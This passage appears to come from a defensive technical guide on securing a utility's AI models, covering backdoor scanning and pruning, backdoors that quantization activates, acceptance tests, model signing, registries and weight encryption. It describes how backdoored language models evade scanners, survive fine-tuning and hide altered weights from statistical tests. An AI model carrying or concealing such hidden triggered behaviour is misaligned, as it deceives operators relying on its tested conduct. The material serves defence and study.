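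| Khilar's weight analysis | Two small language models | Found part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors | An attacker who knows the rule can evade it |
| Scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* | Eight models | Identified all 3 backdoored models | Labelled all 5 clean models suspicious |
| Text search by Hughes and colleagues | 1 billion to 70 billion weights | Ranked the trigger first in 14 of 28 cases | The list already contained the trigger |

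Microsoft's scanner was tested on a small number of models. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%. It also missed five backdoored models, about one in eight. If the utility thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that its model had a backdoor of this kind, a clean scan would reduce that to about 1 in 8,000. A clean scan would be much weaker evidence against a backdoor of another kind, or for a model five times as large as any in the test.

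The scanner also depends on the model outputting its poisoned data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of this assumption with a backdoor triggered by enthusiasm about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model generated freely was related to the backdoor. The test did not use the whole scanner, but it suggests that a trigger defined by a topic or an attitude leaves fewer traces in the generated text than a fixed phrase does.

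It is also unclear how closely a guess must match the trigger. Microsoft found that part of a trigger, sometimes a single piece of text, could activate a backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words sometimes worked too. But the models that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned mostly behaved normally when given a similar but incorrect trigger. An attacker can train a model to ignore near matches, which would make finding the trigger much harder.

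#### Inspecting internal activity

A trigger can change the calculations inside a model before the harmful output appears. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. It found internal signals that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but switching off those signals did not always stop the behaviour.

In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) used a related method on an intrusion detector with about 10,500 weights. They calculated how much each input value contributed to each decision, then grouped similar decisions. Decisions caused by a trigger formed their own group because the same input value dominated them. An analyst could then look at that value and judge whether there was an innocent explanation.

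Internal inspection works only if some of the data contain the trigger. In the intrusion-detector experiments, it was enough for 1% of the samples to contain it. A utility that tests its predictor on clean historical readings may have no such samples. The method is therefore more useful for checking a suspicious data set, or for raising an alarm during operation, than for clearing a new model.

#### Comparing independent models

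NCSC-NZ suggests training several models on different data for the same problem and investigating when one gives a different result from the others. The utility could compare the vendor's predictor with a simple model trained on the utility's own records and with a fixed vibration limit. If the predictor classified a pump as healthy while the other two raised an alarm, an engineer would inspect the pump.

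Unlike the other methods, comparing several models can detect hidden behaviour without anyone looking for a trigger, because a trigger in live data that suppresses one model's output should not affect the others. Before deployment, however, the comparison reveals nothing unless the test data contain the trigger. It also fails if the models share an ancestor or a poisoned data set, so the utility should check their lineage in the AIBOM. Models without hidden behaviour also disagree, and a small utility can investigate only a limited number of disagreements.

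### Can an operator remove a backdoor?

Some researchers try to remove a backdoor by pruning, or deleting the parts of a network that seem to support it. Hughes and colleagues removed half of certain components from their backdoored models. For backdoors that made a model answer harmful requests, the success rate fell from about 21% to between 7% and 10%. The models also lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test.

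Pruning was less effective against backdoors that made answers negative. Removing half of the components reduced the backdoors' success rate only from 46% to about 26%, and the models again lost about a quarter of their score on the knowledge test. When the researchers removed 90%, the backdoors worked 61% to 81% of the time, while the models did no better than chance on the knowledge test. Pruning may be more practical in a small network if the operator knows the trigger. Høyheim and colleagues removed connections that their intrusion detector used mainly for triggered inputs, and report that the detector still worked normally on other traffic.

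Fine-tuning on clean data can also weaken a backdoor, but the *Sleeper Agents* experiments showed that some backdoors survive it. Fine-tuning may also activate a backdoor designed to be triggered that way. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a newer method, targeted latent adversarial training, has improved removal when the trigger is unknown. Reese and colleagues still consider complete removal unsolved, because nobody can be certain that the repaired model is clean.

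The utility should therefore replace a suspicious model rather than try to repair it. It can choose another language model from a developer it trusts. For the predictor, it can require the vendor to find the cause and retrain from a clean starting point.

### Backdoors that quantization activates

Quantization stores a model's weights at lower numerical precision so that the model needs less memory. At half a byte per weight instead of two, the language model would shrink from 140 GB to about 35 GB and could run on a much cheaper server. Quantization normally causes a small loss of quality, but an attacker can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and badly after quantization.

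The attack exploits rounding. Many slightly different weights round to the same value, so the attacker can first choose harmful rounded weights and then look for full-precision weights that behave well but round to them. In the simplified pump predictor, suppose that quantization rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of 0.5:

| Model | Full-precision weights | Score | Rounded weights | Score after rounding |
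|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8, 0.3, −2.0 | 1.8 (alarm) | 1.0, 0.5, −2.0 | 3.0 (alarm) |
| Altered | 0.74, 0.24, −2.26 | 1.18 (alarm) | 0.5, 0, −2.5 | −0.5 (silent) |

Both scores use the earlier readings of 4 for vibration and 2 for temperature. The altered model raises the alarm at full precision but not after rounding. In a real attack, the rounded model could also contain a backdoor and behave normally in most tests. The attacker has to predict which rounding method will be used, but many people use the same standard tools.

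Quantizing the model in-house does not help, because a correct conversion activates the behaviour. For the same reason, *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) excludes this attack from those an operator can catch by proving that a quantized file matches its source. The utility therefore has to test the quantized file. Comparing the quantized model's answers with those of the full-precision model may also help, since a large difference on some kind of question would need an explanation.

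### An acceptance test for the pump predictor

NSA and its partners recommend testing a model's accuracy, robustness and possible vulnerabilities after any modification. The utility should test the complete package in the configuration it will use, including the preprocessing, alarm threshold and runtime. It should write down the pass conditions before it sees any results. It should also use records the vendor has never had, because the vendor may have trained the predictor on the failures in records it has seen.

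The following conditions are invented, but they show how specific a test can be:

| Test | Condition for passing |
|---|---|
| Readings from 60 pumps that later failed | The predictor warns at least 30 days ahead for 48 pumps, and catches more failures than the fixed vibration limit |
| 2,000 weekly records from healthy pumps | It raises no more than 20 false alarms |
| Separate results for each type of pump | If a type has too few recorded failures, crews continue their routine inspections of it |
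| Missing, frozen, swapped or impossible readings | It reports an error instead of a low failure score |
| Search for simple triggers in the readings from failing pumps | No narrow range of values silences the alarm without a physical explanation |
| Comparison with a simple model trained by the utility | An engineer can explain every large disagreement |

The trigger search covers every reading and every pair of readings. At a million tests a second, it would take about three hours for all 60 pumps. If the predictor passes, the utility runs it on live readings for three months while crews keep to their old inspection schedule. This trial may expose problems that do not appear in the historical data, such as network delays.

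Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations use a dedicated testing team or a certification body. Few small utilities could afford their own team, but several customers of the same vendor could share the cost of an independent test. Each customer would still have to test the predictor on its own pumps.

### An acceptance test for the language model

The utility tests the quantized language model with the tokenizer, chat template, settings and search software that staff will use. If it plans to fine-tune the model on repair records, it does so before the test.

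Maintenance staff write 300 questions about safety procedures and find the correct answers in the original records. They should include some questions that the records don't answer, to see whether the model invents an answer. Staff ask each question several times because the model's answer can vary, but they count the repetitions as one test. If all the answers are safe, the rate of dangerous answers to similar questions is probably below 1%. A 1% rate would still be too high for anyone to isolate a pump without checking the procedure.

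Next, staff add possible triggers to the questions and look for sudden changes in the answers. They try dates, the names of plants and suppliers, common software commands and the markers in the chat template. They also put hidden instructions into copies of some repair records to test for prompt injection. Staff put the same questions to a language model from another developer and check the original records wherever the two models' answers differ.

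The utility should also use a backdoor scanner if it can obtain one that works on a model of this size. If the scanner finds a working trigger, the utility rejects the model. If it only flags the model as suspicious, staff need to know how often it also flags clean models. The general benchmark scores that developers publish are little help in detecting backdoors. Hughes and colleagues found that backdoors changed average scores by no more than about 2.5%. Scores on a test of truthfulness changed by up to 10%, but the researchers could see this only because they had a clean version of each model for comparison.

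When either model passes, the utility records the settings, the results and the hashes of all the files it tested. NSA and its partners advise organisations to fully evaluate a new version before deploying it. A different level of quantization or a new chat template should count as a new version, even if the supplier keeps the old version number.

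## Signing and versioning: showing that a model is the one approved

The utility's test results no longer apply if someone alters a model after approval, so the utility needs to check each time a model starts that the files on the server are the ones it approved. A hash shows whether a file has changed, and a digital signature shows who vouched for it.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 digits and letters. The same file always produces the same hash, and there is no publicly known practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

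A hash is useful only if the utility has a trustworthy copy to compare it with. If the vendor publishes the hash on the same website as the file, an intruder who replaces the file can replace the hash too. A digital signature avoids this problem by using a pair of keys. The vendor computes the signature from the hash using a private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but an intruder who replaces the file cannot sign the replacement without the private key.

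The utility also has to know that the public key belongs to the vendor. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular person or company. It usually comes from a certificate authority, an organisation whose own public key the utility's software already trusts. A utility with only one or two vendors could manage without an authority. An engineer could collect the vendor's public key in person, or call a phone number in the contract to confirm the key's hash.

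### The OpenSSF Model Signing format

A model package contains several files, and signing each one separately leaves a gap. An intruder could combine the signed weights from version 3.2 of the predictor with the signed configuration from version 3.1, and every signature would be valid. The OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) format instead covers the whole package with one signature, as Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (2025). OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, developed it with companies including Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer. Signing and checking take four steps:

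1. Hash each file. The vendor's software computes a hash for the weights, the configuration and every other file in the package. It can split a very large file into portions and hash them at the same time.
2. List the hashes in a manifest. The manifest pairs each file's name and location with its hash. The software writes the list in a standard layout, so the same files always produce the same manifest.
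3. Sign the manifest. The software stores the manifest and the signature in a separate file, together with the material needed to check them. The model's own files stay unchanged, so the method works with any model format.
4. Verify before loading. The utility's software checks the signature and confirms that it comes from a signer the utility trusts. It then hashes the files on the disk and compares the results with the manifest.

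A shortened, invented manifest for the predictor might look like this:

| File | SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|
| weights.safetensors | 7c41…e09b |
| preprocessing.py | 52fa…1c38 |
| config.json | d906…77ae |

If an intruder raises the alarm threshold from 0 to 2, the hash of config.json changes and verification fails, even though the weights are unchanged. The signature does not cover anything outside the package, such as the runtime, so the utility has to control the version of that software separately.

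The person running the check can also tell the software to skip certain files. By default, the tool that implements the format skips files from Git, a version-control program, according to its documentation (Sigstore, *model-signing 1.1.1*, 2025). The signature does not protect skipped files, so the utility should keep the list of files to skip short and delete the files on it.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends signing a model as soon as possible after training. If the vendor waits until publication to sign, an insider could alter the weights first, and the signature would cover the altered version. The paper also recommends that customers check the signature straight after downloading the model and again just before loading it. The second check guards against tampering on the customer's own systems. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi,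 2025) cites the case of an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, who sabotaged the company's internal models.

A supplier can also sign other claims about a model. CoSAI describes claims about provenance, such as which data and process produced the model, and about properties, such as its score on a test. The signature shows who made the claim and that nobody has edited it since. The claim may still be false, but if the utility discovers this, it will know which signer to stop trusting.

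Signed claims could also document the chain behind the pump predictor. The research group, the contractor and the software firm would each sign their own output and record the hash of the model they started from, so the utility could trace the predictor back to the original vibration model. If the software firm signed nothing when it converted the file, the utility could not confirm that the converted weights came from the contractor's.

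### Stored keys and keyless signing

A signer can keep a private key for years, either in an ordinary file or on a hardware device that uses the key without revealing it. The OMS tool supports both. It also supports a method from Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, that is called "keyless" because the signer has no long-term key to look after.

In the keyless method, the signer logs in to an existing account with Google, Microsoft or GitHub. Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that ties the account to a temporary key. The software signs the manifest with this key, and Sigstore records the event in a public log from which entries cannot be removed. To check the signature, the customer specifies which account should have signed and which company manages the login. The software also confirms that the log contains the signature.

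| | Stored key | Keyless signing with a public log |
|---|---|---|
| What the signer must protect | The private key, for as long as customers trust it | The login account |
| If a thief signs a model | The owner may not find out until someone discovers the model | The signature appears in the log, where the owner can notice it |
| What the customer needs | The signer's public key or a certificate | The account name, the login provider and Sigstore's own trusted keys |
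| Use on an isolated network | Works without outside services | Difficult without a private copy of the service |

The log deters misuse only if someone reads it, so Sigstore advises signers to watch for unexpected entries under their own name. This is an advantage over a stored key for a model developer with thousands of customers, but it is less useful for a utility that signs a few files a year for its own servers. A public log would also reveal when the utility approves a new model.

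Signing with a stored key suits an isolated OT network. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, explains that isolated systems need signatures made with a key or certificate, because checking a keyless signature requires access to Sigstore's public services. An operator can run a private Sigstore service on its own network, but a small utility would then have to maintain a certificate service and a log, even if it had only two models to sign.

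The utility can avoid this by using two signatures. Staff check the supplier's signature, whatever the signing method, on the quarantine computer before disconnecting it from the internet. After a model passes all its tests, the utility signs the approved files with its own key. The OT server holds only the utility's public key and accepts only the utility's signature, so it never needs to contact the supplier or Sigstore.

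The utility should keep its private key on a hardware token, which is hard to copy. An intruder who controls the computer might still use the token while it is plugged in, so staff should keep it in a safe and take it out only to approve a model. A large quantum computer could break the tool's elliptic-curve keys, so the utility will eventually have to switch to quantum-resistant signatures.

### Which suppliers sign their models

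NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. However, an NVIDIA white paper says only that the company has started signing models there, with complete coverage as an "eventual goal". Customers should therefore check that the version they want has the "Signed" badge.

The catalogue also includes models from other companies, such as Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature on such a model shows that NVIDIA published the package, but a customer would need a signature or hash from Meta to confirm that the Llama weights are the ones Meta released.

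NVIDIA tells customers to download the certificate from its own server. An intruder who controlled both the catalogue and that server could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together. It is much safer to download the certificate once, confirm it through another channel and keep it than to fetch a new copy for every check. NVIDIA's software for running models compares checksums (short values like hashes) automatically, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes the signature check as a separate step, so a customer who relies on the default settings may never check a signature.

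IBM signs models in its Granite family with Sigstore and tells users to check that the signature comes from one particular IBM account. This check is essential because anyone can open an account and sign a model with it, so a valid signature from an unknown account proves very little.

Model signing is still fairly new. Sigstore labelled the October 2025 release of the OMS tool "alpha", which normally means developers expect to change it. CoSAI recommends the format anyway, and the utility can use the tool even if its suppliers do not sign their models. If the pump vendor has no signing process, for example, the utility can ask for the hashes by letter or phone, check the delivered files against them and then sign the files itself.

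### What a valid signature shows

A valid signature shows that someone who controlled a particular private key or account signed a list of hashes, and that the files match that list. Whether the files deserve trust depends on who signed it and what they knew.

If the contractor unknowingly fine-tuned a backdoored vibration model and the pump vendor signed the finished predictor in good faith, the signature would still be valid. Once someone discovered the backdoor, the utility could use the signature to prove where the file came from, and other customers could use it to check whether they have the same file. Only the acceptance test might have found the backdoor earlier.

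A thief with the vendor's private key can alter the predictor and sign it as the vendor. Every customer's check will succeed until the vendor discovers the theft and tells them to stop trusting the key. Even then, customers may struggle to tell good files from bad ones, because a signature made with a stored key has no trustworthy date unless an independent service recorded it. Keyless signing leaves no long-term key to steal, although a thief could take over the signer's account. The utility's second signature limits the damage in both cases, because the thief's predictor would still have to pass quarantine and testing before the utility signed it. A thief also could not use a stolen vendor key to replace a model already in service.

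An attacker can restore an old, flawed version of a model without forging anything. Suppose predictor 3.1 reported healthy pumps whenever a temperature sensor froze, and the vendor corrected this in version 3.2. An intruder who can write to the utility's model store could put back version 3.1 with its original signature. Verification would succeed because the files match the manifest and the signer is genuine. Kliukovkin points out that an attacker could also substitute a different model from the same signer. The check should therefore require the expected model name and version as well as the expected signer. Kliukovkin's design leaves open how to ensure that a signed model is recent enough.

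The utility can solve this more easily than a large cloud platform because it runs only two models. It can configure each server to accept only one set of hashes. The predictor's server would then reject both the old predictor and the language model, even if their signatures were valid. To return to an earlier version after a bad update, the utility would have to approve that version again.

### Why a signed quantized file may not match its source

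The developer of a language model usually signs the full-precision weights, if it signs anything. Many users run a smaller, quantized file that someone else made. Liu and Tsai investigated whether an outsider could confirm such a file's stated source by repeating the quantization and comparing the two files bit for bit.

A study took the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of GGUF files in August 2026 and excluded two that contained no weights. None of the remaining 198 recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion. The missing information was the build environment, meaning the compiler, the type of processor and the arithmetic settings behind the program that quantized the model. The GGUF format has no field for these details, so the omission is partly due to the format and not just to careless publishers. Nineteen of the model pages stated which version of llama.cpp, a popular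 program for quantizing and running language models, the publisher had used.

The source material was often available. Liu and Tsai could find full-precision weights and any calibration data the conversion needed for 148 of the repositories. That number includes cases where the weights came from the stated base model, which may differ from the fine-tuned model that the publisher converted. It falls to 111 when only repositories that supplied the weights themselves are counted.

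#### Reproducing the files

Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files, two from each of four repositories by the same publisher. The publisher disclosed more than most, including its full-precision weights and calibration files. Using only the information on the model pages, they reproduced one of the eight. When they supplied two settings that the pages omitted, they reproduced seven on x86 processors, which most desktop computers and servers use, and five on an ARM processor.

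One setting the model page omitted was the recipe that assigns a precision to each block of weights. The publisher had stored some blocks at higher precision than the four bits suggested by the label "Q4_K_M". Liu and Tsai could read the recipe from the finished file. For one small model, they could reproduce none of the 23 quantized versions from the page alone, but all 23 on x86 once they had the recipe.

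The other omitted setting controls how the processor rounds. Suppose a computer keeps two significant digits and calculates 1.3 × 1.3 + 0.055. If it rounds after each step, it gets 1.7, then 1.755, which rounds to 1.8. If it rounds only at the end, it gets 1.745, which rounds to 1.7. Some processors combine the two steps this way by default and others do not. During quantization, such small differences can change the scale chosen for a block of weights, and therefore the numbers stored in the file.

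Liu and Tsai tried six configurations on x86 but could not reproduce the file from an older version of llama.cpp, which adapts itself to the exact processor of the computer that builds it. On ARM, two further files differed only in how they stored blocks of zeros, so a hash comparison failed even though the weights had the same values.

The calibration file, which contains statistics collected by running the model on sample text, caused another problem. The quantizer uses these statistics to decide which rounding errors matter most. Liu and Tsai recomputed one calibration file from the same text, but none of its 186 entries exactly matched the original. Quantizing with the new file changed 141 of the model's 335 blocks of weights. Publishers therefore need to release the exact calibration file and its hash, not just a description of how they made it.

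Turning off the combined multiplication and addition removes most of the variation. In one experiment, this made all four file types identical on both processors. The model's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, changed by 0.06%, too little to distinguish from zero. As of September 2026, llama.cpp's developers had not made this the default.

#### Signing the quantized file

When someone quantizes a model and signs the resulting file, their signature does not show that the file came from the developer's source weights. The developer's signature does not show this either, because it covers only the source weights. The person quantizing the model could therefore insert a backdoor and still produce a valid signature.

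Liu and Tsai propose that the converter sign a manifest of everything that went into the conversion: the hashes of the source weights and calibration file, the recipe, the build environment, and the tokenizer and other non-weight parts. Independent groups could then repeat the conversion and publish whether the result matched. This works best if every honest conversion produces the same bytes, because changing even one weight would then change the hash.

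A mismatch proves little if legitimate conversions can differ. Liu and Tsai estimated that, in a model with 1.5 billion weights, an attacker could hide about two million small, randomly placed changes among the harmless differences between build environments. They also showed that a few well-chosen changes could be more dangerous. They slightly altered the weights associated with one word, which made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". None of their three statistical tests detected the alteration.

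Exact reproduction also has limits. A faithful conversion of malicious source weights still passes the check, even if they contain a backdoor that quantization activates. A converter could also choose a calibration file that pushes the rounding in a harmful direction. The manifest would identify the file but not show whether it was harmless.

If the developer of the utility's language model offers a signed quantized version, the utility can use that and avoid relying on another party. Otherwise, it can download the signed full-precision weights and quantize them itself, recording the program version, settings and hashes. It then knows which weights the file came from because its own staff made it. In both cases, the utility still has to test the quantized file.

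### Can a random sample replace a full check?

Repeating the whole conversion takes time, so a verifier might prefer to reproduce only some randomly chosen blocks. Suppose a file has 10,000 blocks and an attacker has altered ten of them. If the verifier checks 3,000 blocks, each altered block has a 70% chance of escaping. The chance that all ten escape is:

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028, or about 3%

The verifier therefore has a 97% chance of finding at least one altered block. For a 95% chance, about 2,590 checks are enough. Liu and Tsai give a simpler formula that overestimates the number of checks needed. For a 95% chance, the verifier multiplies the number of blocks by the natural logarithm of 20 (about 3.0) and divides by the number of altered blocks, which gives about 3,000 checks in this example.

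Sampling works poorly when the attacker changes very little. If only one of 10,000 blocks is different, the verifier must check 9,500 to have a 95% chance of finding it, and changing that one block may be enough to silence an alarm. Sampling may not save much work either, because the verifier needs authentic source weights to reproduce each block. If the developer published only one hash for the whole source file, the verifier must download the entire file to check any part of it.

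A full hash detects a change to one block as reliably as a change to all 10,000, so the utility has no reason to sample once it has approved a file and recorded its hash. Sampling is an option only for someone who has no trusted hash of the finished file and is trying to confirm how it was made.

### Where delivery software skips the check

A signature is useful only if the server checks it. Kliukovkin's July 2026 study looks for gaps in this checking in Kubernetes, software that runs services across many servers. Kubernetes users often package a program and its files as a container image, identifiable by its hash. Before Kubernetes starts a service, an admission check can refuse images that lack an approved signature, but the model may arrive later by another route that this check doesn't cover.

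The study covers four ways of delivering a model in KServe, a platform for running models on Kubernetes:

| Delivery method | What fetches the model | Can an admission check cover the model's files? |
|---|---|---|
| Container image in a helper container | Kubernetes' container software | Yes |
| Container image that the service opens like a disk | Kubernetes' container software | Yes, but current tools need extra configuration |
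| Container image that a start-up program downloads | KServe's start-up program | No |
| Ordinary files in online storage or on a model hub | KServe's start-up program | No |

In the last two methods, the start-up program downloads the model after the admission check. The check can approve an address, but someone may change the files there before the download begins. Kliukovkin describes the last method as the usual one. A team could therefore require signatures for all its software and still run an unverified model.

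Kliukovkin proposes that the start-up program verify the model and refuse to start the service if the hash is wrong, the signature is missing or the check crashes. Refusing unsigned models is important because an attacker who controls the storage can delete the signature. The design also includes a warning-only mode for organisations that are still introducing signatures, but it does not stop an altered model. KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal at the time of the study. The measurements and the code for repeating them are public, but independent tests would be welcome because Kliukovkin wrote the proposal and built two of the delivery methods.

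The study also measured how much checking slows delivery, using 140 GB of files, the size of the utility's language model before quantization. Downloading them took 37 minutes. Computing the hash during the download added less than 0.1%, so speed is a poor reason to leave it out. Reading the files again afterwards to compute the hash added 53%, or almost 20 minutes. These times depend on disk speed and do not include checking the signature.

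Even in Kliukovkin's design, other programs in the same service may be able to change the verified files on disk after the check. If only the main program restarts, KServe does not repeat the check. The utility should therefore give the model's program read-only access to the files, block other programs from accessing them and verify them at every restart.

A small utility may not use Kubernetes, but an ordinary script can create the same problem if it checks the language model's address and then downloads whatever is there without checking the files. The utility's servers should load models only from the internal store and should hash the files before loading them.

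A strict check also gives an intruder a way to stop the service by damaging a file. The utility can accept this for the predictor because crews can return to fixed inspections. For a Level 1 safety model, the utility would need a conventional backup that takes over when the model fails its check.

### Faster checks on the graphics processor

Large models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. Some systems copy weights straight from storage to GPU memory, so a check on the main processor would slow these systems down or miss the data. Gan and Ghodsi's Sentry instead computes the hash on the GPU after the weights arrive.

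An ordinary hash function works through a file in order, which makes poor use of a GPU. Sentry splits the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes all the blocks in parallel. It then combines the hashes in a Merkle tree, hashing them in pairs until only one remains, so changing any block changes the final hash. Sentry compares the final hash with the one in the signed manifest and checks the signature on the GPU as well.

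Gan and Ghodsi tested several versions of the method. The fastest reads the weights directly from the GPU's memory, without first copying them into one continuous area. It computed hashes 11 to 269 times as fast as the conventional method on the main processor. The largest gain was for the SHA3 hash function. With SHA-256, the gain on the same GPU was at most 30 times, because modern main processors have special instructions for that function. For the largest model, the fastest version needed 54 MB of extra memory, compared with 8.6 GB for the version that copied the weights.

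That model had only 1.6 billion weights, so it is unclear how Sentry would perform on one with 70 billion. Sentry also works only on NVIDIA GPUs. It detects changes made before the weights reach the GPU's memory but does not protect them from later changes. It also relies on the computer running the check being secure.

The utility has little need for this speed. A normal processor can hash the 20 MB predictor in a fraction of a second. In the Sentry experiments, the main processor took up to 26 seconds to hash the largest model. At that rate, the utility's 35 GB quantized language model would take about two minutes, which is a reasonable delay for a server that restarts once a month. Sentry would be more useful to a company that constantly loads large models onto new machines and might otherwise skip the check.

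### The utility's model registry

A signature alone does not specify which version the server should run, so the utility records that decision in a model registry, its list of the model versions it has tested and approved. Commercial registries exist, but for two models a text file in a version-control system would be enough if the utility signs each entry and limits who can edit the file.

Each entry describes the complete package, not just the weights. An invented entry for the predictor might look like this:

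| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Pump-failure predictor 3.2, utility approval 1 |
| Source | Example Pumps Ltd; vendor's signature checked on 12 May 2026 |
| Hashes | Weights 7c41…e09b; preprocessing 52fa…1c38; configuration d906…77ae |
| Runtime | Exact versions of the operating system and software libraries |
| Test results | Warned at least 30 days ahead for 51 of 60 failed pumps; 14 false alarms in 2,000 healthy records |
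| Conditions of use | Crews continue routine inspections of submersible pumps |
| Tested by | Maintenance engineer |
| Approved by | Head of operations, 9 October 2026 |
| Status | In service; version 3.1 withdrawn |
| Archived copy | Encrypted, at a second site; hashes and decryption key in a vault at head office |

The weight file's hash should match the one in the vendor's AIBOM. If the utility changes anything in the package, it creates a new entry with new hashes and test results. It also keeps the entries for withdrawn versions so that investigators can find out which model was running on a particular day. If the predictor missed a failure in June, for example, the engineers would need to examine the version in service then.

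Different people should test and approve the model. The tester may have spent months on the project and want it to succeed, while the approver can ask why the predictor missed nine pumps and whether the remaining inspections would catch such failures. The approver then signs the manifest with the utility's key. When starting the predictor, the server checks this signature, confirms that the registry lists the version as in service and compares the hashes. If any check fails, the predictor stays off and the control room receives an alert.

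NSA and its partners recommend keeping an encrypted copy of every release in a tamper-proof archive, with the hashes or encryption keys in a separate vault or hardware security module. If the utility kept the predictor and its only recorded hash in the same place, an intruder could replace both, and the altered copy would appear genuine. Keeping the decryption key elsewhere also prevents someone who steals the archive from reading the model. Staff should retrieve a copy from time to time and check its hash, because they might otherwise discover that the archive is damaged only when they need it.

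The archive also helps after an attack. A failed hash check shows that a file has changed, but not where. Engineers can compare the altered predictor with the archived copy to find exactly which weights or settings changed and work out which pumps the attacker wanted to affect.

The registry is only as trustworthy as the people and computers that control it. An intruder with full control of the predictor's server could switch off the check or replace the utility's public key with their own, so the utility should keep the registry and the signing key off that server. A separate computer should also read the predictor's files regularly and compare their hashes with those in the registry, preferably without relying on software that the intruder could have changed.

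## Encrypting weights in storage, in transit and in use

A signature doesn't stop anyone from copying and reading the predictor's files, so the utility also encrypts them. It needs different techniques for files on a disk, files moving between computers, and weights in a server's memory. Weights in memory are the hardest to protect.

The contract will probably require the utility to protect the vendor's predictor. The downloaded language model needs no encryption unless the utility fine-tunes it on its repair records. Until then, the utility should worry more about the records and the search index built from them, because both describe the plant directly.

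### Envelope encryption

NSA and its partners recommend encrypting stored weights and keeping the keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them without revealing them. The usual method is envelope encryption, in which a data key encrypts the weights and a master key inside the HSM encrypts the data key.

When the utility approves version 3.2 of the predictor, it encrypts the package as follows:

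1. The approval computer generates a random data key of 256 bits and encrypts the package with it.
2. It sends the data key to the HSM, which encrypts it with the master key and returns the result, known as a wrapped key. The master key never leaves the HSM.
3. The computer stores the wrapped key beside the encrypted package and erases the original data key.

The predictor's server reverses the process each time it loads the model:

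1. The server proves its identity to the HSM and sends it the wrapped key.
2. The HSM checks that this server has permission to use the key, records the request and returns the data key over an encrypted connection.
3. The server decrypts the package, checks the utility's signature and the hashes, loads the model and erases the data key.

The utility uses two keys because an HSM is slow and has little storage. Encrypting the 35 GB language model inside one would be impractical, but wrapping a 32-byte data key takes a fraction of a second. NSA and its partners also mention storing the weights themselves in an HSM, which is realistic only for very small models.

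The utility can replace the master key without re-encrypting any model, because the HSM only has to unwrap each data key and wrap it again. If a data key leaks, the utility must re-encrypt that model with a new key, although this doesn't protect copies already stolen. Each version should have its own data key, so that a leaked key exposes only that version. Separate keys also make deletion easier, because once the utility destroys every copy of a version's keys, nobody can read that version, even from a forgotten backup. The utility should keep the keys for any version that investigators may need later.

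Envelope encryption protects the predictor from someone who steals a disk, copies a backup or administers the storage system. It offers little protection from an intruder who controls the running server, because the intruder can request the key just as the server's own software does.

### Encryption that fails to detect changes

The same guidance advises operators to encrypt safetensors files "to protect their integrity and confidentiality". All encryption is meant to keep data confidential, but only some methods also protect its integrity.

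One common encryption method combines each bit of the file with a secret bit. A secret bit of 1 flips the file's bit, and a 0 leaves it unchanged. Repeating the operation decrypts the file. An intruder without the key can therefore flip a bit in the decrypted file by flipping the same bit in the encrypted file.

In the simplified pump predictor, a single bit determines whether the vibration weight is 0.8 or −0.8. Flipping it in the encrypted file changes the failure score from 1.8 to −4.6, and the alarm doesn't sound. The intruder has to know where the bit is, but could find it using another customer's copy of the predictor. With that copy, the intruder could also work out which bits to flip to change 0.8 to 0.2 or any other number.

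Authenticated encryption prevents this. The widely used AES-GCM method computes a short tag from the encrypted data and the key. The server recomputes the tag when it decrypts the file and rejects the file if the tags differ. AES-GCM can encrypt at most about 69 GB in one operation, so the software would have to split the language model's original 140 GB into pieces. It must then authenticate each piece's position and the total number of pieces, or an intruder could reorder or remove some of them.

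Full-disk encryption usually has no tag for detecting changes to the data. With the most common method, a change to the encrypted disk scrambles 16 bytes, or four of the predictor's weights, and the computer reports no error. Disk encryption also unlocks the whole disk when the server starts, so any program with permission to read the files can then read them unencrypted.

| Protection | Can a thief read the file? | Does the server notice a changed weight? | Who can make an altered file that the server accepts? |
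|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a tag | No | No | Anyone who can write to the storage |
| Authenticated encryption | No | Yes | Anyone with the data key |
| Signature | Yes | Yes | Only someone with the signing key |
| Signature and authenticated encryption | No | Yes | Only someone with both keys |

Authenticated encryption can't replace the signature, because a server that can decrypt the predictor could also encrypt an altered one. It also doesn't stop an intruder from restoring an old encrypted version with its old wrapped key. The utility therefore signs the files before encrypting them, and the server still compares the decrypted files with the hashes in the registry.

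Large platforms also treat confidentiality and authenticity separately. Kliukovkin notes that KServe can already decrypt a model inside a protected environment, but its developers were still reviewing a proposal to check signatures. A KServe user could therefore keep a model secret from the storage provider without knowing whether it was the approved one.

### Sending a model over a network

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind secure websites, encrypts data sent between two computers and detects changes made in transit. At the start of a connection, the computers agree on temporary keys, and the server presents a certificate to prove its identity. NSA and its partners recommend the latest version of TLS.

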